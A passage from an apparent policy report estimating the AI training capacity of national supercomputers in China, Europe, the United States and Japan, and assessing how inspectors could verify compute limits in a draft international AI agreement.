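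Europe's total is also the least realistic estimate of what one government could do, because it combines machines in Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Finland and France, and several countries share time on some of them. The JUPITER row gives a better upper estimate for a single European state breaking an agreement. But the European total omits Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, which together have about 18,000 Nvidia GPUs and would probably add eight or nine exaflops. The American total also omits some smaller machines, such as Perlmutter.

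Fugaku alone is a poor measure of how much AI training Japan's national supercomputers could do. The national research institute AIST runs ABCI 3.0, a machine for AI research. Its roughly 6,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs give it a 16-bit peak of about 6 exaflops. At 25% utilisation, it could do more than ten times as much training as Fugaku in the same time.

### Why a total is not one run

A state could not simply combine these machines for one large training run, because the sites would have to exchange results after every step. Suppose China trained a dense model with 405 billion parameters on its three machines, using a batch of 16 million tokens. Each step would take 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about six seconds at the machines' combined speed in the middle case. Each site would then have to send and receive 810 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, which would take 65 seconds in each direction over a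 link of 100 gigabits per second. The chips would therefore be idle most of the time.

Some training methods exchange data much less often. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The slow link would then matter much less, but the three machines would still differ in chips, speed, memory and software. A team would have to maintain three versions of its training program, check that they gave compatible results, and divide the data so that the fastest site did not wait for the slowest.

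It is therefore safer to estimate the largest single training run from the largest machine than from the total. In the middle case, that machine provides about 60% of the total in China, 53% in Europe and 39% in the United States. Aurora would do nearly as much training as El Capitan, because its higher utilisation makes up for most of its lower peak performance.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and smaller runs

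The total is more meaningful for work that a state can divide into independent jobs, such as fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. In the middle case, all of CNIS could do this in less than two hours, or 1% of it in about a week. In 90 days, the whole machine could do about a thousand such jobs, one after another or side by side.

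Smaller training runs are just as easy to divide among machines. The brain-image project in *Samples, Sources, Space* used 316,000 chip-hours on JUPITER to train its models. Running four fifths of the time, the whole machine could repeat that work nearly 130 times in 90 days. The project then trained 124 linear probes, small classifiers that test what a finished model has learned. These used about 33,000 chip-hours, or roughly 260 each. Before a large run, developers also need many small ones to choose a design, and a state could spread these over all its machines.

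In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computing time. It is also much easier to split across separate sites than ordinary training. A billion tokens of finished text is only about 4 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can send in less than a second. The training site would have to send new weights to the other sites from time to time, but not after every step.

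The formula for training compute is a poor guide to how well a machine can produce attempts. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than peak speed. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* gives a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator in CNIS, compared with 4 for each LX2 processor in LineShine. Multiplying bandwidth per chip by the number of chips gives about 181 petabytes per second for LineShine, 81 for CNIS and 31 for OceanLight. LineShine has half of CNIS's 16-bit peak but more than twice its memory bandwidth, so it may be the better machine for producing attempts.

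### Comparison with large models

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several commercial models, and Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known run. The last two columns show how long CNIS and El Capitan would need for the same amount, with middle utilisation and four fifths of the time available:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of the estimate | Months on CNIS | Months on El Capitan |
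|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | high precision | 3 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | low precision | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 19 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | approximate | 62 | 30 |

The estimates for the Claude models are rough. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI infers the compute from comments about the model's cost and gives a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. For Opus 4, it guesses the compute from the likely size of earlier models.

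By these estimates, a government with one of the largest scientific machines could in a few months match the training compute of some leading models from early 2025, but it could not keep up with AI companies today. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP if Grok 4 was typical for its date. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The four American machines together would need about two and a half years to reach even this lower figure, and the three Chinese machines together would need about eight.

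### Comparison with commercial data centres

The largest known AI data centres had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in ITPro. The public machines are tiny by comparison:

| | H100-equivalents | Share of the 15.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| China's three machines | 38,000 | 0.24% |
| The five European machines | 45,000 | 0.29% |
| The four American machines | 99,000 | 0.63% |
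| All of these and Fugaku | 185,000 | 1.2% |

Epoch AI counts by 8-bit speed, which could change the percentages by a factor of about two at most. The 15.8 million also leaves out many AI chips. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that Epoch AI's dataset covered only 26% of world capacity in March 2026, when it included 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation. China's three machines equal only 0.7% of even that 5.2 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a figure similar to the 15.8 million, but it counts all AI chips sold worldwide as of January.

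A later edition of Epoch AI's dataset lists Colossus 2, a single commercial site, at about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, eight times the combined total of these public machines. The four American machines have about the capacity that Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has since doubled every seven months.

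China's national supercomputers are also a small part of the country's own capacity. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026, more than three times the national supercomputers' total. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about a third of her estimate for all of China's AI compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The three national supercomputers would add about 2% to that total.

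Countries' shares of public machines also differ from their shares of all AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found in early 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset and China 15%, while the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had marginal shares. Among the public machines counted here, the United States has 54%, Europe 25% and China 21%. An agreement that covered only commercial data centres would therefore leave out a larger share of Europe's capacity than of America's.

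### Planned machines

The US Department of Energy expects its next flagship supercomputer, Discovery, in 2028. Tom's Hardware describes Discovery and Lux as parts of a single deal worth a billion dollars but gives no low-precision peak for Discovery, so this estimate uses the price. At El Capitan's cost of very roughly $13,000 per H100-equivalent, a billion dollars would buy about 77,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting Lux leaves about 67,000, which would raise the American total by two thirds. Discovery could well be larger, because newer chips usually provide more 16-bit speed per dollar. Oak Ridge may also shut down Frontier once its successor is running, offsetting part of the gain.

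ITPro describes Alice Recoque as France's first exascale machine and Europe's second. El Capitan reaches about two thirds of its FP64 peak on HPL. If Alice Recoque does the same and scores one exaflop, its FP64 peak will be about 1.5 exaflops. Recent accelerators run 16-bit arithmetic 8 to 32 times as fast as FP64, so its 16-bit peak could be from 12 to 48 exaflops, or between half and twice JUPITER's.

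Europe has also awarded a 387 million euro contract for Lumi-AI to a group led by the French company Bull. At El Capitan's cost per H100-equivalent, this would buy roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents. Lumi-AI and Alice Recoque together could roughly double Europe's total, or more than double it. The GPUs planned for Fugaku's successor should increase Japan's total by a larger proportion than any of these machines will increase the total for Europe or the United States.

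Commercial sites will probably grow faster than national supercomputers. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion data centre will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 55 times the rough estimate for Discovery. New national machines would let a state train larger models in secret than it could today, but they are unlikely to increase the public sector's share of the world's AI compute.

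### Which input moves the result most

The table below starts from the middle estimate for China's three machines over a full year, 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and changes one input at a time:

| Input | Values compared | Result (10²⁵ FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the machines | an ordinary award; the whole machines | 0.6–16 | 27 |
| Time | 90 days; one year | 3.9–16 | 4 |
| Machines included | the three documented ones; those plus two possible Sugon clusters | 16–50 | 3 |
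| Utilisation | low; high | 9.5–22 | 2.3 |
| Sites used | CNIS alone; all three | 9.6–16 | 1.7 |
| Node counts | lowest published; highest published | 15.5–16.2 | 1.04 |

The share of the machines matters by far the most. Varying both the share and utilisation gives results from 0.4 × 10²⁵ to 22 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixtyfold range. The machines' peak performance is already known fairly well, so a more accurate node count would hardly narrow that range.

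The table leaves out the number format because CNIS has no published FP8 speed and LineShine and OceanLight have no FP8 hardware. The format matters more for Europe and the United States. If FP8 sped up training by a quarter, as it did for a while for the Apertus team, the middle estimate would rise by about a quarter for the European machines with Nvidia chips and by about 12% for the United States, where only El Capitan and Lux have FP8 hardware.

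For a state that meant to break an agreement, how much of each machine to use and for how long would be political choices. If we assume that the government takes whole machines for a year, the largest remaining uncertainty for China is whether Sugon's clusters are one machine or three, followed by utilisation. For the United States, the obvious gap in the evidence is El Capitan, which has 45% of the combined peak but no published training run. Raising its utilisation from 10% to 25% would add 17 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, slightly more than China's total in the middle estimate.

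## What the totals mean for verifying an agreement

How much these totals matter depends mostly on where an agreement sets its limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets them low. Besides the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it has three other limits that affect scientific machines:

- A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let inspectors see the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve it in writing. (The commentary on this article mentions reporting without approval, so the point may not be settled.)
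- Further training of a finished model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. This applies to every model that exists when the agreement takes effect.
- Any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility under monitoring.

The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of such a cluster. Seventeen GH200s, 42 MI250Xs, or 66 of LineShine's LX2 processors are enough to exceed the threshold. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, and 33 of them contain 66 processors.

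The table shows how long each machine would need to reach the draft's limits if a run used every node at the middle utilisation from the previous section. The last column is for a much looser limit, about the size of Grok 4's training run, and assumes the machine is available four fifths of the time.

| Machine | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (ban on further training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on any training) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (looser rule) |
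|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 2.5 years |
| Aurora | 23 minutes | 4 hours | 1.6 days | 2.7 years |
| JUPITER | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 3.4 years |
| CNIS | 44 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 years |
| Frontier | 57 minutes | 9 hours | 4 days | 7 years |
| LineShine | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days | 12 years |
| Fugaku | 26 hours | 11 days | 110 days | 190 years |

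Scher and colleagues publish similar times for clusters of different sizes, but they assume FP8 at 50% utilisation. Frontier would reach the ban's threshold in less than a day on those assumptions. However, it has no FP8 hardware and probably runs at about 20% utilisation, so it would need five times as long.

Under the draft, inspectors could not rely on stopping a training run in progress, because a state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself and El Capitan could pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than two days. Unless inspectors monitor such a machine continuously, they would find out about a run only after it had passed the limit. Under the looser rule, they would have years to notice the run.

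### How much attention supercomputers deserve

One view is that verifiers should spend little effort on these machines. The public ones counted in the previous section together have about 1.2% as much capacity as the largest commercial data centres. Inspectors' time is limited, and smuggled chips in China probably have many times the capacity of the country's three documented machines. A government planning to cheat would also have little reason to choose a famous machine with a known address, a large power supply and hundreds of outside users. Eight of the machines have more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size at which Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find even an undeclared site.

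Defenders of this position can also argue that a run just over the limit would not be very dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level of leading models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they count 50 to 100 existing models above it. One more illegal model of that size would add little to these. A run much larger than those used for the largest commercial models would occupy a supercomputer for years.

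The other position is that supercomputers should be compared with the computing power that remains if an agreement works, rather than with commercial capacity, because the companies' data centres would then be either switched off or under watch. The largest cluster that anyone could then own without monitoring has 16 H100-equivalents. El Capitan equals about 2,800 of those clusters and LineShine about 700, and their chips are already joined by fast networks. Each machine also belongs to a government that signed the agreement. A state can use reporting duties, sales records and the police against a company, but it would not use them against its own secret project, so other countries would have to rely on their own inspectors and intelligence.

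Even a low limit may have to fall further as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, LineShine would need only about six hours to reach a capability that now takes it a week of training. The draft would ban research into such methods, but a state that broke the rule on training might also break the ban on research.

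China's domestic processors strengthen the second position. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips, which only a few companies can make, from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. They adopt the definition of an AI chip used in American export controls, which leaves out most CPUs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, likewise judges most CPUs too weak to need monitoring for now in its *Summary* of that work. Ordinary CPUs are that weak, but LineShine's are powerful enough to need monitoring.

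The newer draft handles this better, though not perfectly. Its definition covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and adds that hardware made for other purposes may count if it can be repurposed effectively. A government could still argue that a processor built for weather models does not qualify. The commentary suggests asking whether a cluster's total speed exceeds the threshold and whether it could be set up for training. That test is better, and a treaty should put it in the main text.

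The draft's supply-chain measures have a similar gap. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with factories that make high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced logic chips. OceanLight's processor is made on an older 14-nanometre process, and the machine probably uses ordinary memory, since its memory bandwidth is low. A scheme that tracked only the most advanced parts could therefore miss a second machine like it. The draft's wider category of "advanced" chips, which goes back to 28 nanometres, would include its processor.

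For a rule that limits training at the scale of Grok 4, the first position is stronger, and verifiers could leave today's national supercomputers out of routine inspections. For the draft's limits, the second is stronger, because a single machine could break the main ban in days. Most of these machines are well known, so adding them to an inspection scheme would take little effort. Undeclared machines and those that do secret work would be harder to cover.

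### What inspectors could do at a declared machine

Estimates of how soon verification could work differ because counting chips is much easier than knowing what they are doing. MIRI thinks inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

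**Registration.** Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to submit a register of its clusters, with the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Much of this information is already public for open machines. The register would be most useful for cases like Sugon's clusters in Zhengzhou, where it could show whether China has one machine or three. It would give a machine's capacity but not its use, and a state could leave a machine out.

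**Hardware inspection.** Inspectors could count the nodes, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register and run a short low-precision benchmark on some nodes. This would catch a wrong chip count or an understated 16-bit speed. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras, mainly to make sure no one removes, adds or alters chips between visits. Inspectors would not need to see any user's code or data, so this is probably the least controversial measure at an open centre.

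A centre can keep scheduler records of what its chips have done, and inspectors can then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The draft's low limit makes it very demanding, because El Capitan could do about 200 times as many operations in a year as the ban allows in one run. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of its work, compared with about 99% for CNIS and 98% for LineShine. Under the looser rule, El Capitan could not complete a forbidden run in a year even if all its work were unexplained.

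Inspectors could check a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 512 Frontier nodes, the number that Geiping and colleagues used, would take about 74 days at 20% utilisation, or 147 jobs of 12 hours. If each job had a 2% chance of a thorough check, the chance of at least one check would be

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁷ ≈ 95%

This assumes that the records list every job and that a check always detects training. One way to check a job is to repeat part of it and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the inspectors learn only whether the declaration was true. No such data centre exists yet. It would have to be large, or repeat only a small part of each job, because many scientific jobs use thousands of nodes.

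**Power records.** A power meter can expose a false log, for example one that lists nodes as idle while the machine draws full power. It is less useful for identifying what the machine is computing. National supercomputers are busy most of the time, so high power use is normal, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could disguise training as other work. They consider the method more reliable if inspectors first see the code of a permitted program and record its power use, then later check that the pattern stays the same. That could suit a company that runs one model for months, but it would be harder on a supercomputer, which runs hundreds of different programs that researchers keep changing.

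**Continuous monitoring.** A monitor that counted only 16-bit and 8-bit matrix operations could separate much of a supercomputer's ordinary work from AI training, because most traditional simulations use FP64. Inspectors would have a harder task at a commercial data centre, where they would have to distinguish training from running finished models, and both use low-precision arithmetic. The monitor would work best on machines such as El Capitan and JUPITER, whose chips have powerful low-precision units that traditional simulations hardly use. However, some simulations do use low precision, and more will if methods for imitating FP64 on AI chips succeed.

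The operator controls the software, so inspectors could not rely on counts from the machine itself. Scher and Thiergart favour a second, secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagreed about hardware of this kind, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

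A simpler method that looks promising for commercial sites would not suit supercomputers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with only slow links between the groups. The chips could still run models for users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Large simulations also need fast links across thousands of nodes, so the restriction would prevent most of the work governments bought these machines to do.

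Interviews with staff and outside users may reveal the signs of diversion described earlier, even if the logs do not show them. The draft would protect people who report violations, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. Interviews that reveal nothing are weaker evidence, because only a few people may know about a secret project.

### Scientific models

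Permitted AI research would complicate all of these checks. The draft encourages AI for fields such as climate modelling, drug discovery and materials science, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. But its compute limits apply to any training run, whatever the subject. Several ordinary scientific projects described earlier would need approval:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft |
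|---|---|---|
| MatRIS-MoE, smallest version (atomic forces) | about 2 × 10²² per pass through the data | needs approval |
| FORGE, largest version (scientific text) | 3.5 × 10²² | needs approval |
| AERIS, 40 billion parameters (weather, projected run) | somewhat more than 5 × 10²³ | needs approval |
| Apertus, larger version (general language model) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | banned |

Approval would require American and Chinese inspectors to read the training code of materials laboratories in each other's countries. It would also slow research, since even short runs could need approval. El Capitan can pass the threshold in 21 minutes. The draft lets its technical body exempt whole categories of safe work, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. A broad exemption would spare scientists the paperwork, but it would add large, legal training runs to the records that look much like forbidden ones. AERIS and the satellite-image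 model on LineShine are both transformers, like most language models, so inspectors could not use an operation counter or a power meter to determine whether a model was processing pixels or words.

They would have to look at the training data or test the finished model. Even that would leave borderline cases. AuroraGPT, for example, learns partly from general web text, so it may pick up many skills unrelated to science. An exemption based on what a model can do would therefore be safer than one based on a project's name. But it would also require more access, and MIRI notes that evaluators are still struggling to keep up with the abilities of new models.

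### Classified machines

Secrecy would prevent much of this at a weapons laboratory. Inspectors could not read the code of a nuclear simulation or rerun it elsewhere. Even a list of jobs could be sensitive, because their size and timing might show what the laboratory is working on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a site's location or computing capacity alone can reveal strategic information. El Capitan's location and capacity are already public, so registering it would reveal little new information. The United States might also accept a supervised count of its chips, but verifying what the machine does would still be difficult.

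The draft allows different rules for sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. In the best case, a sealed device would report only the total number of low-precision operations, and nothing about individual jobs. But the laboratory would have to trust that the device did not leak secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust that the laboratory had not altered it. A high total would also prove little if the laboratory used AI in its weapons research, because it could not show that work to anyone.

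A blunter option is to switch off the low-precision hardware. The draft permits restrictions on number formats to help distinguish AI from other work, and this restriction would hardly affect traditional weapons simulations. It would slow training but not prevent it. An MI300A's FP64 peak is an eighth of its 16-bit peak, so at the same utilisation El Capitan would need about 12 days for 10²⁴ operations instead of a day and a half.

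Arms control offers some precedent for partial access. The 1987 INF Treaty on American and Soviet missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, the vehicles that left, but not enter the factories. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate, whereas a finished AI model can fit on a few disks. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside would give only clues.

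If monitoring fails, the draft requires the owner to power the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. The United States and China could probably avoid this requirement, because each would have a veto over the technical body's decisions and a surprise inspection would need the consent of both. The United States could therefore block a visit to Livermore, and China could block visits to its own laboratories. Their rivals would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants, and on the threat of leaving the agreement.

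Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where they can. That advice is sensible for new commercial data centres but comes too late for El Capitan, whose chips do simulations and AI equally well. If the United States kept the machine closed to inspectors, other countries would have to allow for up to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of unverified training a year, the high estimate from the previous section. That is more than half the compute used to train Grok 4. Careful accounting at Frontier or Aurora would not reduce this amount.
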